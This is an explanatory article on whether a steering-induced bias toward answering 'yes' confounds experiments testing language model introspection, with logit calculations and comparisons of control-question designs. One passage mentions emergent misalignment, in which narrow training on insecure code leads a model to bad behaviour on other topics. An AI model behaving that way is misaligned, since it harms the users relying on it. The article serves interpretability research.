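# Affirmative bias as a confound in tests of language model introspection

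## The injected-thought test and the objection to it

Affirmative bias is a language model's tendency to answer yes for reasons unrelated to the question. It may confound experiments on machine introspection, meaning that it could produce the same result as introspection would. In these experiments, researchers alter a model's internal activity while it runs, ask whether it detects the alteration, and count a yes as evidence that it can report on its own internal states. But the alteration may itself make the word "yes" more likely, in which case the model would answer correctly without having detected anything.

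Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published the experiment in October 2025. Other groups have since run versions of it on open-weight models, and they disagree about how strongly a "yes" answer supports a claim of introspection.

### Activations, logits and steering vectors

The models are transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, from which the model draws its next token.

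For a yes/no question, the useful quantity is the Yes–No logit difference, the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a difference of *D* makes "Yes" *e*^*D* times as likely as "No". For example, "No" is about 400 times as likely as "Yes" at *D* = −6, and "Yes" is about seven times as likely as "No" at *D* = +2. Anything that increases the difference makes "Yes" more likely relative to "No", whatever the question is about.

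Directions in the space of possible residual streams correspond, at least roughly, to concepts. A steering vector, or concept vector, is a direction of this kind, and researchers obtain it by subtraction. To make one for bread, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He recorded the same thing for 100 baseline words (desks, honey, justice and so on) and subtracted their mean:

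*v*(bread) = *a*(bread) − mean of *a*(*w*) over the baseline words *w*

Here *a* stands for the recorded activation. The subtraction largely cancels whatever all such requests have in common, for instance that a user wants information and a reply is due. The remainder mostly concerns bread, but Lindsey concedes that his vectors may also carry other meanings for the model, and the subtraction does not guarantee that the remainder is neutral between "Yes" and "No".

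Injection means adding the vector back while the model works on some other text. If *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, the model continues its computation with

*h* + *α* × *v*

in place of *h*. The multiplier *α* is the injection strength. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and always injected at the layer from which he had taken the vector. Strengths are not comparable from paper to paper. The experiments in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), a paper on training small models to introspect, first rescale each vector to length one, so that a strength of 4 there can be a much smaller or larger push than a strength of 4 in Lindsey's work.

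### Lindsey's experiment

The prompt opens with a user who claims to study transformers and to have found patterns in the model's activity that correspond to concepts. The user says they can inject these patterns, or "thoughts", into the model's "mind", and that half of the trials will contain an injected thought about a specific word and half will be controls. After a scripted acknowledgement from the model, the user announces the first trial and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" Injection starts at the line break before that question and continues through every token of the reply.

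Lindsey used 50 randomly selected words, including dust, trumpets, secrecy, volcanoes and bread, and ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the right concept or something close to it. The claim had to come no later than the first mention of the concept, so a reply that denied any injected thought, began talking about amphitheatres and then corrected itself did not count.

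Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at their best settings. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model. Lindsey recorded no false positives from the production models, the versions Anthropic offers to customers, in 100 trials without injection. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. With 50 trials per setting, 20% is ten successes, and choosing the best of many layers and strengths probably inflates the figure a little. But a trial counted as a success only if the model both claimed to detect a thought and named it correctly, so the models claimed detection at least that often at those settings.

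Opus 4.1 failed most trials. When the injection was weak, it usually denied that anything was there. When the injection was strong, its replies became confused. Under a strong "dust" vector, it described a faint speck of dust as though one lay in front of it, and even stronger injections produced garbled text. Detection needs a strength between these extremes, which Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), calls a "sweet spot".

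The control trials, which have no injection, are needed because some models claim to detect an injected thought whether or not there is one. Lindsey saw this in several "helpful-only" variants of Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, and in base models, which have had no training as assistants. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) report that the base version of Gemma3-27B, an open-weights model from Google, claimed detection on 42.3% of trials without injection and on about 40% of trials with it (at strengths up to 4). Its claims therefore carry no information about whether a thought was injected. Such claims are informative when a model makes them on a fair share of injection trials and never on control trials.

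The 20% figure applies to Claude models that Anthropic had released by the autumn of 2025, and Lindsey finished his experiments before Sonnet 4.5 came out. In July 2026 Anthropic returned to a variant of the test in Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with Sonnet 4.5 as the default model. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reply so that it already claimed to have detected an injected thought, which gave the model no opportunity to answer no. They looked only at which word came next. With no injection, the most likely word was "elephant". When they added a vector for "lightning" to the user's message, it was "lightning", and across many concepts the model named the injected one in most trials. Neither Anthropic paper gives a detection rate for a Claude model released in 2026.

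### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey does not treat every true statement by a model about itself as introspection. He sets four criteria.

Accuracy requires that the description of the internal state be correct. Grounding requires that the description depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. If a model describes itself as a transformer because its training data contained that sentence, the description is accurate but not grounded. Internality requires that the causal path run inside the model. A model that writes a paragraph about the sea and then infers that someone has injected "ocean" fails this requirement, because it relies on its own output, which an outsider could also read.

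The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to test. The model must register a fact about its own state before or while it reports that state, and the report must derive from what it registered. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins with the usual "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then supplies "love". The sentence is true, but before its last word the model never represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

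Lindsey says he has not directly demonstrated metacognitive representations. His evidence for them is indirect and depends on the form of the question. He asks the model whether there is an injected thought, rather than what it is thinking about, because an impulse to say the word could be enough to answer the second question. Since the model answers no on control trials, he reasons that a yes on an injection trial requires the model to have somehow recognised the unusual state and converted that recognition into an answer. The dispute over affirmative bias is about this inference.

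### Detection and identification

The question in Lindsey's prompt has two parts, which need different explanations. Detection is the model's claim that there is an injected thought, whether or not it names the concept. Identification is naming the concept correctly.

Identification is less surprising than detection. A steering vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely in nearly any context, which is what researchers ordinarily use steering vectors for. Macar and colleagues note that if the vector is injected at a late layer, the model can simply read the word out. A model can even name the concept while denying that it detects one. In one of Lindsey's trials, a model injected with "ocean" replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

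Detection seems at first to have no such easy route. The bread vector represents bread, but it does not obviously represent the proposition that somebody has tampered with the residual stream. To answer correctly for the right reason, the model has to compute whether its own state fits the rest of the context, then turn the result into a yes or a no. Both Lindsey and Macar et al. single out detection as the part that needs explaining.

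To measure the halves separately, Macar and colleagues use these rates:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| True positive rate | Claims of detection, as a share of trials with injection |
| False positive rate | Claims of detection, as a share of trials without injection |
| Introspection rate | Claims of detection with the right concept, as a share of trials with injection |
| Forced identification rate | Right concepts, as a share of injection trials in which the researchers have already written the claim of detection into the reply |

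Lindsey's 20% is an introspection rate, while the lightning experiment of 2026 measures forced identification, and results on different measures can differ widely. Macar and colleagues found a true positive rate of 10.8% and an introspection rate of 4.6% in the ordinary assistant version of Gemma3-27B at strength 2, so more than half of the detection claims did not correctly name the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) sort detection claims from Qwen and Llama models into correct, wrong and vague, and conclude that these models can detect an injection without reliably identifying it.

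### The objection

The simplest form of the objection is that injection causes a general yes-bias. Adding a concept vector may raise the score of "Yes" relative to "No" for reasons unrelated to recognizing the injection. The model would then answer yes to the question about injected thoughts, and to many other questions as well. Lindsey himself raised this as an "uninteresting" explanation of his results, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* later presents it as the correct explanation for the small models tested there.

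An affirmative bias caused by the injection fits the data better than one might expect. A yes produced by this bias is accurate because a vector was injected, grounded because the model would have answered no without it, and internal because the vector acts before the model has written a word. The answer fails only on metacognitive representation, the criterion Lindsey could not test directly.

Naming the injected concept correctly does not show that the model detected the injection either. The vector biases the model toward saying "Yes", and because it is still in the residual stream a few tokens later, it also makes the model say "bread". These two separate effects produce a reply that passes all of Lindsey's grading rules, including the rule about order, because the "Yes" comes first in any case.

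The natural response is to point to the false positive rate. If the model were merely inclined to say yes, surely it would sometimes do so when there was nothing to detect? For a standing inclination, like that of the Gemma base model, this is right, and the control trials exclude it. But the objection concerns an inclination that the vector brings with it, and trials without injection never contain the vector. To see what would be informative, one has to vary the question as well as the injection:

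| | "Do you detect an injected thought?" | An unrelated question whose right answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Source of the false positive rate. Both accounts predict no. | Both accounts predict no. |
| Injection | Source of the true positive rate. Both accounts predict more yes. | Introspection predicts no. General yes-bias predicts more yes. |

True and false positive rates both come from the left-hand column, where the two accounts make the same predictions. Lindsey's summary score, successes minus false positives, also uses only that column. The subtraction corrects for the model's tendency to say yes without the vector, but not for any increase in that tendency caused by the vector.

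Suppose the Yes–No logit difference is −6 without injection, and the injected vector adds 8 to it on every question. If the model must answer Yes or No, it claims detection on about 0.25% of control trials, so a run of 100 will most likely contain no false positives. With injection, the difference becomes +2 and the model claims detection on about 88% of trials. These two rates make the model look like an excellent detector, but it detects nothing in this example because the vector shifts every answer toward Yes, whatever the question. Running ten thousand more control trials would only make the estimate of the 0.25% rate more precise.

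Injecting a different vector does not separate introspection from bias either. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which represent no known concept, and at a size matching a concept vector of strength 8, the model claimed to detect an injection on 9 of 100 trials. But a random vector is still an injection, so yes is still the right answer, and either introspection or bias could produce it. A control question can separate the two if its right answer does not depend on the injection and it is asked while the same vector is in place. Lindsey used 20 such questions, including "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", and reported no increase in yes answers across the set.

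*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* expresses the comparison in logits. For each question, take the Yes–No logit difference with injection and subtract the same difference without it:

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with injection − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without injection

Δ is the baseline-corrected shift. Genuine introspection should produce a large Δ on the question about injected thoughts and a Δ near zero on the control question, whereas a general yes-bias should produce the same Δ on both. In the invented example, Δ is 8 on both questions. The prediction of equal shifts assumes that the bias affects every question equally, and an injected vector could produce a yes without introspection in other ways.

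## How an injected vector can produce a yes without detection

An experiment can cause a model to report accurately on its own state through a route that doesn't involve that state. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) named this problem causal bypassing and argued that the detection half of Lindsey's test largely avoids it. A bias toward yes is a reason to doubt that argument. Such a bias can arise in several ways, which affect the Yes–No logit difference differently.

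### Causal bypassing

To find out whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes with it. They hope the intervention changes the report by changing the state. But the intervention may also cause an accurate report without going through the state the report describes. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to take risks, and it then describes itself as risk-seeking. The training may have created both the preference and a separate stored belief that the model has it. In that case, the model would keep reporting the preference even if the preference vanished. Or suppose researchers put a hint in a prompt, and the model both uses the hint and mentions it. The hint may have caused the mention directly, whether or not the model's reasoning relied on it. Morris and Plunkett's third example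 is the bread vector, which can make a model name bread directly.

They therefore considered naming the concept weak evidence, but detection much stronger. Their example is a vector for text in capital letters, computed from the difference between uppercase and lowercase text. Because that vector is unrelated to the idea of having received an injection, they could see no way for it to make a model report one except through the altered state. In November 2025 they knew of no other experiment that effectively ruled out a bypass. Lindsey uses detection to argue for metacognitive representation, but they think it matters more as evidence for grounding, which they regard as the more basic criterion.

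Morris and Plunkett's argument depends on the content of the vector, but a vector can produce a "yes" to a yes/no question without having the right content. The question already contains the proposition that somebody has injected a thought, so the model only has to add "yes". An injection that makes the model more likely to say yes to any question can therefore lead directly to the report, in the way they thought implausible. They later added a note to the post conceding that detection might not avoid the problem either.

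Such a yes still counts as grounded by Lindsey's definition. Morris and Plunkett also require that the path run through the state being reported. This is awkward to apply in an injection experiment, because the injected vector is itself the altered state and everything that affects the answer passes through the residual stream. If the model says yes because the vector has a component along some direction that favours "Yes", the answer depends on that component rather than on the injection as such. With only that component removed, the model would answer no, even though a foreign vector, perhaps nearly as large as before, remained in its residual stream. If ordinary text happened to produce the same component, the model would answer yes without any injection.

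Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used similar reasoning in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report their own low-level signals, such as the activation of a single neuron, and checked the reports both when the text determined the signal's value and when the researchers overwrote that value while the model ran. They accept a report as faithful only if the model does well in both conditions. A model that is accurate only on natural values must be reading something correlated with the signal, which they count as causal bypass, while one that is accurate only on overwritten values is detecting anomalies without reading the natural signal. Ordinary fine-tuning gave high accuracy on natural values, but for signals in late layers, away from the end of the text, accuracy on overwritten values was no better than chance.

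Lindsey's test resembles the overwriting condition alone, which a yes-bias would pass.

### Three ways to move the answer

Here *b* is the Yes–No logit difference on a given question before injection, and *D* is the difference with the vector injected. If the model must answer Yes or No, it says yes with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*D*), which is above one half exactly when *D* is above zero. A standing tendency to say yes, which *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* calls affirmative response bias, is a high value of *b*. The explanations that compete with detection concern the change from *b* to *D*.

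**The linear confound.** Here the vector adds to the difference in proportion to its component along a fixed direction *w*:

*D* = *b* + *α* (*w* · *v*)

The dot product *w* · *v* is positive if the concept vector points partly along *w*, negative if it points partly against it, and zero if the two are at right angles. *w* is the same for every question, though *b* varies. In their study of Gemma, Macar and colleagues consider the possibility that the model "detects" those concepts whose vectors happen to line up with a direction that promotes affirmative answers. This would explain why a model reports some concepts often and others hardly ever, even if it doesn't recognize any injection.

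The idea is plausible because the last step of a transformer is close to linear. Apart from a rescaling, the Yes–No logit difference is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector, the output matrix's row for "Yes" minus its row for "No". If the injected vector reached the last layer unchanged, *w* would equal this difference between the rows. In practice, the injection also changes the outputs of the layers in between, and *w* stands for their combined effect.

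A small enough injection has a roughly linear effect in any smooth system, including one that detects injections. A straight line at low strengths on a plot of *D* against strength is therefore not evidence of a confound. The linear confound is distinctive because it requires the same *w* for every question and a line that stays straight up to the strengths at which the model starts to say yes.

**The shift toward uncertainty.** In this case, injection makes the model less sure of whatever it would have answered:

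*D* = *k* *b*, with *k* between 0 and 1

The stronger the injection, the smaller *k* becomes. *Introspection or confusion?* (Godet, 2025) gives this kind of explanation for yes answers in small models. The Yes–No logit difference is around zero on average, so a generic disturbance tends to move a very negative value closer to zero. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists greater uncertainty, along with yes-bias, as something that controls must exclude.

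One possible cause is that a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. If the injected vector is as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, their sum is √2 times as long, and rescaling shrinks the part that carries information about the question to 71% of its former size. If the vector is twice as long, 45% remains. Later layers may make up for some of the loss, so these figures do not give *k* directly, but they show how an injection can weaken an answer without favouring yes or no.

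Shrinkage can make a model that would normally say no nearly indifferent, but it cannot make "Yes" more likely than "No", because *k* *b* has the same sign as *b*. If a model says yes to the introspection question on most injection trials, shrinkage alone cannot be the reason. It could account for lower rates. For example, a yes on 20% of trials requires a *D* of about −1.4, which is −4 shrunk to 35% of its size. If each vector also shifts *D* a little up or down at random, *D* will land above zero for some vectors, and the model will mostly say yes for those.

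**The prompt-specific yes-bias.** The last rival is a push that depends on how the question is put:

*D* = *b* + *m* *c*

*c* is the push toward yes that the injection gives on the introspection question, and *m* measures how much of that push another question receives. *m* is 1 for the introspection question itself, close to 0 for a geography question asked on its own, and may lie anywhere between for a question with the same wording or the same story about an experimenter. Lederman and Mahowald introduced the term because the Qwen model they studied showed little general yes-bias on plain factual questions but, at many injection layers, was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself.

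In a reply to Morris and Plunkett's post, a commenter named Derek suggested how a vector for oceans could favour yes on only one kind of question. Their added note refers to this mechanism. Suppose a playwright has bet that he can work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The play already has a scene in which the neurosurgeon Penfield stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient report an image of an aardvark, so the patient's first word must be "yes". The patient says yes because that lets the playwright use his word, not because the playwright has detected anything in the patient's brain.

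Mild steering toward "ocean" tends to produce a sentence that leads up to the word, such as one about walking on the beach, rather than the word immediately. The same effect might produce a yes in Lindsey's prompt, where claiming to detect a thought is a natural way to lead up to a concept. A yes to "Is the Earth flat?" doesn't lead up to any particular concept, so the bias would appear on the introspection question but not on the usual controls.

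Lindsey responded with a follow-up experiment, reported in the same discussion, that added "If not, tell me about a concept of your choice" to the question. A model biased toward mentioning oceans can then say no and still mention them. The results were similar to the original ones. Macar and colleagues later gave Gemma and Qwen the same option, and also tried a prompt that penalizes the model for mentioning any concept. They still found moderate detection rates with no false positives. This is fair evidence against the explanation that the model says yes in order to name the concept. It doesn't rule out other prompt-specific biases, because every one of these prompts still asks about injected thoughts, and an injection might favour yes in that setting for some other reason. One participant in the discussion proposed a harder test, in which the prompt announces thoughts about one concept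 while the researchers inject another. A bias toward mentioning the injected concept would then be less likely to produce a yes.

### A worked example

Let *b* be −4 for the introspection question and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?" The −4 is realistic for a small model, since Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured −3.96 on their version of the question in Llama 3.1 8B. The −12 represents a question that a model has almost no doubt about.

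| What the injection does | Introspection question: *D* and chance of yes | "Is the Earth flat?": *D* and chance of yes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no injection) | −4, 1.8% | −12, 0.0006% |
| Adds 5 on both questions | +1, 73% | −7, 0.09% |
| Shrinks both to 40% | −1.6, 17% | −4.8, 0.8% |
| Adds 5 on the introspection question only | +1, 73% | −12, 0.0006% |

Suppose an injection adds 5 to the log-odds of yes on both questions, which multiplies the odds by *e*^5, or about 148. The model then claims an injection on about three trials in four, but says that the Earth is flat on only about one in 1,100, because the odds of yes on that control question were so small to begin with. A researcher who records only the answers over a few hundred trials will very likely see what looks like a model that detects injections and still answers other questions correctly.

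Any common push between 4 and 12 flips the introspection question to yes but leaves the control question at no. Under the linear confound, the push is proportional to injection strength, so flipping the control question takes three times the strength that flips the introspection question. Godet points to such a range of strengths in Mistral 22B, where the model said yes to the introspection question and no to the control although injection affected both alike. Strong injections also garble a model's replies, so the model may stop answering sensibly before the control flips.

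Shrinkage looks different in logits. The introspection question moves by +2.4 and the control by +7.2, because the control started further from zero. The control's larger shift does not quite refute introspection, because a model that detected injections could also be subject to shrinkage, which would hide part of the signal when a researcher subtracts one shift from the other.

If the injection shifts the logits by 5 toward yes on the introspection question alone, the answers and logits look exactly as they would if the model had detected something. Asking more questions about the shape of the Earth won't reveal this bias. That requires questions that resemble the introspection question but have a different right answer.

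### Questions normally answered yes

Most control questions in these experiments have the answer no, and on such questions a push toward yes and a shift toward uncertainty both raise *D*. On questions that a model normally answers with yes, the push raises *D* and the shift lowers it. For example, if *b* is +12 for "Is the Earth round?", a push of 5 raises *D* to +17, while a shift toward uncertainty that shrinks it to 40% lowers it to +4.8. Detection should barely change *D* on this question, and neither should a prompt-specific bias, unless the question has the same surrounding text as the introspection question.

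Lederman and Mahowald's models answered yes to a few of the control questions even without injection. Qwen said yes when asked whether household fires can destroy diamonds and whether it could remember earlier conversations. With injection, it said yes on 51.5% and 54.0% of trials. Llama also said yes to the diamond question without injection, but on only 30.1% of trials with it. The vectors were the ten that each model had detected most often, so a general yes-bias should have kept these answers at yes. Instead they weakened, and Qwen's ended up close to one half, as a shift toward uncertainty predicts. Shrinkage alone cannot explain Llama's 30.1%, because it cannot turn a positive difference negative. But Lederman and Mahowald asked each question only once without injection, and a single yes is compatible with a *b* barely above zero, or even below it, so these three figures are only weak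 evidence.

The two kinds of question are most useful together, because an injection may push and shrink at the same time:

*D* = *k* *b* + *p*

Here *p* is a push common to all questions. Suppose "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −12 and moves by +9.2, while "Is the Earth round?" starts at +12 and moves by −5.2. The average of the two shifts is +2, which is *p*. Half their difference is 7.2, which is 60% of 12, so *k* is 0.4. With the same values, shrinkage moves the introspection question from −4 to −1.6 and the push brings it to +0.4, so the model says yes about 60% of the time with no detection and no bias peculiar to the prompt. Only a shift larger than the predicted +4.4 would need one of those to explain it. The flat-Earth question alone would not be enough to separate push from shrinkage, because both contribute to its +9.2 shift.

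### Reversing the vector

Since a vector has a direction, one can also inject its opposite, −*v*. Under the linear confound, *v* and −*v* cannot both make yes the likelier answer to a question that the model normally answers with no. Suppose that they did. Then both differences would be above zero:

*b* + *α* (*w* · *v*) > 0

*b* − *α* (*w* · *v*) > 0

Adding the two lines gives 2*b* > 0, so *b* is positive, which contradicts the assumption that the model normally says no. The contradiction remains if the two injections have different strengths, because with *b* negative, the first line requires *w* · *v* to be positive and the second requires it to be negative.

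The result also holds for sampled answers, where a model may say yes on some trials even when no is more likely. If *v* raises *D* above *b*, then −*v* at the same strength lowers it below *b* by the same amount, so the two vectors cannot both raise the rate of yes above the rate without injection. In the worked example, a vector that adds 5 produces a yes on 73% of trials and its reverse produces one on about 0.01%, compared with 1.8% without injection.

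Macar and colleagues apply this reasoning to pairs of concepts, injecting the difference between two concept vectors in one direction and then in the other. Because the proof uses only one question, it doesn't require *w* to be the same for all questions. If both directions produce a yes, the result therefore also rules out a prompt-specific bias that is linear in the vector. It doesn't rule out effects that depend on the size of the injection instead of its direction. Suppose that any large disturbance adds 5 to the Yes–No logit difference on every question. Then *v* and −*v* both bring the introspection question to +1, and the model has a general yes-bias that is not linear in the vector. A prompt-specific bias can respond to size in the same way. Shrinkage can also raise the rate of yes in both directions, though pure shrinkage keeps each rate below one half.

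A real detector should in most cases respond to both directions, since −*v* is as foreign to the context as *v* is. The predictions so far are these, for vectors and strengths at which the model says yes to the introspection question more often than it does without injection:

| Account | Shift on an unrelated question normally answered no | Shift on an unrelated question normally answered yes | Effect of −*v* on the introspection question |
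|---|---|---|---|
| Linear confound | Same as on the introspection question | Same again, so yes becomes firmer | Fewer yes answers than without injection |
| Shift toward uncertainty | Upward, and larger the firmer the no | Downward, so yes becomes weaker | More yes answers, but fewer than half |
| Prompt-specific yes-bias | Near zero | Near zero | Depends on whether the bias follows direction or size |
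| Detection | Near zero | Near zero | More yes answers |

The last two rows can coincide completely, which is why prompt-specific bias is the hardest of the three to exclude.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest another deflationary account, in which a model may notice that something is irregular without registering that the irregularity lies in its own internal states. They added trials in which they manipulated the prompt and left the activations alone, and three open-weight models could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. This is not a yes-bias, because the model's yes depends on detecting something. The account also shares the predictions for detection, since the model's answers to questions about the Earth would not shift and it could respond the same way to *v* and −*v*. Distinguishing such a model from one that monitors its own states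 therefore requires trials in which the irregularity is in the text, because comparing shifts in the Yes–No logit difference across unrelated questions cannot separate them.

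## Unrelated questions scored by the model's answers

The simplest check for a general yes-bias is to ask unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 twenty such questions under injection. Ten were about the world, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and ten were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. Each question was the whole prompt, without the story about a researcher who injects thoughts.

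Injection did not increase the number of yes answers, but the vectors were strong enough to affect the replies, which mentioned the injected concept more often as the strength rose. At high strengths, the replies became incoherent and amounted to neither yes nor no, so they could not show a yes-bias even if the model had one. The result at strength 2 is therefore the informative one, because the replies stayed coherent and Opus 4.1 was near its best at detecting injected thoughts.

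In *Introspection or confusion?*, Godet complained that Anthropic listed its control questions without presenting the data. That complaint doesn't apply to the January 2026 version of Lindsey's paper, which plots the rate of yes answers. But Godet also wanted to see the Yes–No logit difference, which can show a shift toward yes that a count of answers misses when the model is very confident in no. For example, a shift of 3.6 logits would raise the probability of yes from 0.7% to about 20%, which is Opus 4.1's success rate, but on a question where the probability starts at 0.005%, the same shift would raise it to only 0.17%.

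Lindsey also tried a question on which Opus 4.1 was much less firm: "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" The model said yes on 20% of trials without injection and on 42% with it, at strength 2 in the best layer. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had noticed the concept. An injected vector is arguably something unusual, so this is not a proper control, but the result does suggest that injection can add yes answers with little recognition of the injected concept. The rise is about 1.1 logits. On the introspection question, where the model says yes at most about 3% of the time without injection, the same increase in logits would produce about 8%, well short of the observed 20%. With so few trials, though, the true increase could be nearly twice as large, which would account for most of the difference.

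### Removing the vector before the question

Researchers who have a model's weights can read the probability of "yes" directly, even when the model would almost never say it. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, did so with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model for programming. In the first turn, the model reads a description of the experiment and a fixed reply containing only a pair of brackets, while Vogel applies a vector for "cat" or "bread" to layers 21 to 42 of 64. Vogel then removes the vector, and in the second turn the user asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. The reply starts with the fixed words "The answer is", and Vogel records the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

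At that point, the injection can affect the model only through its cache, the intermediate results that a transformer stores for earlier tokens and uses through attention. The vector is no longer being added to the residual stream while the model chooses its word, so it can't bias the answer directly. The altered cache could still bias later answers toward yes.

With a short prompt, the cat vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.150% to 0.522%, so under ordinary sampling the model would still nearly always answer "no". Vogel then added a document to the first message. It contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper and an explanation of how transformers can access their earlier states. With the document, the cat vector raised the probability of "yes" from 0.757% to 53.1%, and the bread vector raised it to 20.2%.

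For the control, Vogel kept the long first message and the injection and changed only the question. Vogel excluded four of Lindsey's 20 questions because the model's probability of answering yes was above 1% even without injection. On the other 16, the average probability of yes rose from 0.001% to 0.005% with the cat vector and from 0.001% to 0.003% with the bread vector. This is a harder test than Lindsey's because the questions follow the same message about injected thoughts. If that message made the injected model more likely to say yes to any question that followed, the controls should have shown it.

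In percentage points the contrast is enormous, 52 against 0.004. But the control questions started so low that a moderate push could hardly have moved them. The Yes–No logit difference allows a fairer comparison:

| Cat vector, strength 20 | Probability of yes | Yes–No logit difference | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection question, short prompt | 0.150% → 0.522% | −6.5 → −5.3 | +1.25 |
| Introspection question, with the document | 0.757% → 53.1% | −4.9 → +0.1 | +5.0 |
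| Introspection question, with filler text of equal length | 0.020% → 4.2% | −8.5 → −3.1 | +5.4 |
| Introspection question, document plus a wrong location for the injection | 3.3% → 22.3% | −3.4 → −1.3 | +2.1 |
| 16 control questions, with the document | 0.001% → 0.005% | about −11.5 → −9.9 | about +1.6 |

The shift in the last row is imprecise because rounding alone allows values from 1.1 to 2.4 logits, and an average probability over 16 questions mostly reflects the few closest to a yes. But a common push of 5 logits would have raised the controls to about 0.15%, thirty times the recorded value. Adding a common shrinkage does not make the general explanation fit, because shrinkage moves the firmest answers most and the controls have the firmest answers. With the document in place, an effect shared by all questions would account for about a third of the movement on the introspection question,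 and no more than half even at the upper end of the rounding range.

The result is much weaker with the short prompt. Answers to the introspection question shifted by 1.25 logits with the cat vector and 0.25 with the bread vector, which is no more than the controls shifted with the long prompt. Vogel reports no controls for the short prompt.

Filler text raised the rate of yes answers to only 4.2%, which Vogel took as a sign that the document had not worked through its length alone. In logits, however, the injection causes a larger shift with the filler prompt (5.4) than with the document (5.0). Length may well explain the size of the shift, since the vector acts on more tokens in a longer prompt. The document's content makes the model more likely to answer yes with or without an injection, by about 3.6 logits compared with filler, and that is enough for a similar shift to produce a majority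 of yes answers.

The wrong-location result holds up better. Vogel used it against the objection that strong steering shrinks every answer toward a coin flip. When the prompt falsely placed the injection only between the brackets of the fixed reply, the model started nearer to indecision than with the accurate prompt, and it moved less. Shrinkage alone would have to remove nearly all of the model's initial confidence in its answer to produce the accurate-prompt result. The same shrinkage would then have moved the wrong-location case by about 3.4 logits, but it moved by 2.1. A bias that depends on the wording of the prompt could still explain the difference.

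Vogel also replied to that objection that this model becomes confused only at much higher injection strengths. At strength 500, the bread vector raised yes to 50% on both the introspection question, even with the short prompt, and the control questions. At strength 20, the controls stayed at no. This is good evidence that the main experiment was far from causing general confusion. The injection could still have had some general effect, because logits can shift considerably before answers change.

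In one experiment, Vogel had a fine-tuned version of Qwen process the first turn, instead of adding a vector, and then returned to the original model for the question. The fine-tuned version came from research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, here on insecure code, leads to bad behaviour on other topics. The probability of yes rose from 0.757% to 6.0% on the introspection question and from 0.001% to 0.016% on the controls. In logits, the shift was larger on the controls, at about 2.8 against 2.1 for introspection. *Latent Introspection*, the larger study that followed, repeated the swap and found that yes rose by 11.9 points on ambiguous control questions and by 0.8 points on introspection. The paper does not interpret the result as detection.

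### Four kinds of control question

*Latent Introspection* extends the design to nine concepts, with ten separately trained vectors for each, and to 24 prompts, which combine four descriptions of the intervention with one of five documents or none. It also adds controls that do not start near 0%. The shifts below are for prompts that describe the injection accurately:

| Question | Example | Yes without injection | Largest average shift |
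|---|---|---|---|
| Always no (16) | Is Australia larger than Asia? | Near 0% | Under 0.2 points |
| Always yes (8) | Is the Earth a planet? | Near 100% | Under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous (6) | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | Around 50% | Under 10 points |
| Confusing (4) | Do snakes have eyelids? | Unreliable | 25.8 points |
| Introspection | Do you detect an injected thought? | Depends on the document | 39.1 points |

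The confusing questions are the four that Vogel dropped. The 39.1-point increase in yes, from 0.8% to 39.9%, comes from the prompt with the document about transformers. In several other conditions, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the introspection question. With no document, yes on the introspection question rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

The researchers take the small shifts on factual questions as evidence that injection does not simply push the model toward yes. Taken alone, the limit of 0.2 percentage points is weak evidence, because a small change in probability can be a large change in logits. A rise from 0.01% to 0.21% is about 3 logits. From a start of 0.001%, the average in Vogel's data, a rise of 0.2 points is 5.3 logits. The introspection question moved by about 4.4 logits, so an equal push on every question would stay within the limit. The always-yes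 questions cannot reveal such a push either, because their probability of yes is already near 100%. They are better evidence against shrinkage of the logits, since cutting a yes at +12 logits to less than about half that value would lower its probability by more than 0.2 points. An appendix to *Latent Introspection* plots the shifts in logits, but the argument in the text relies on percentage points.

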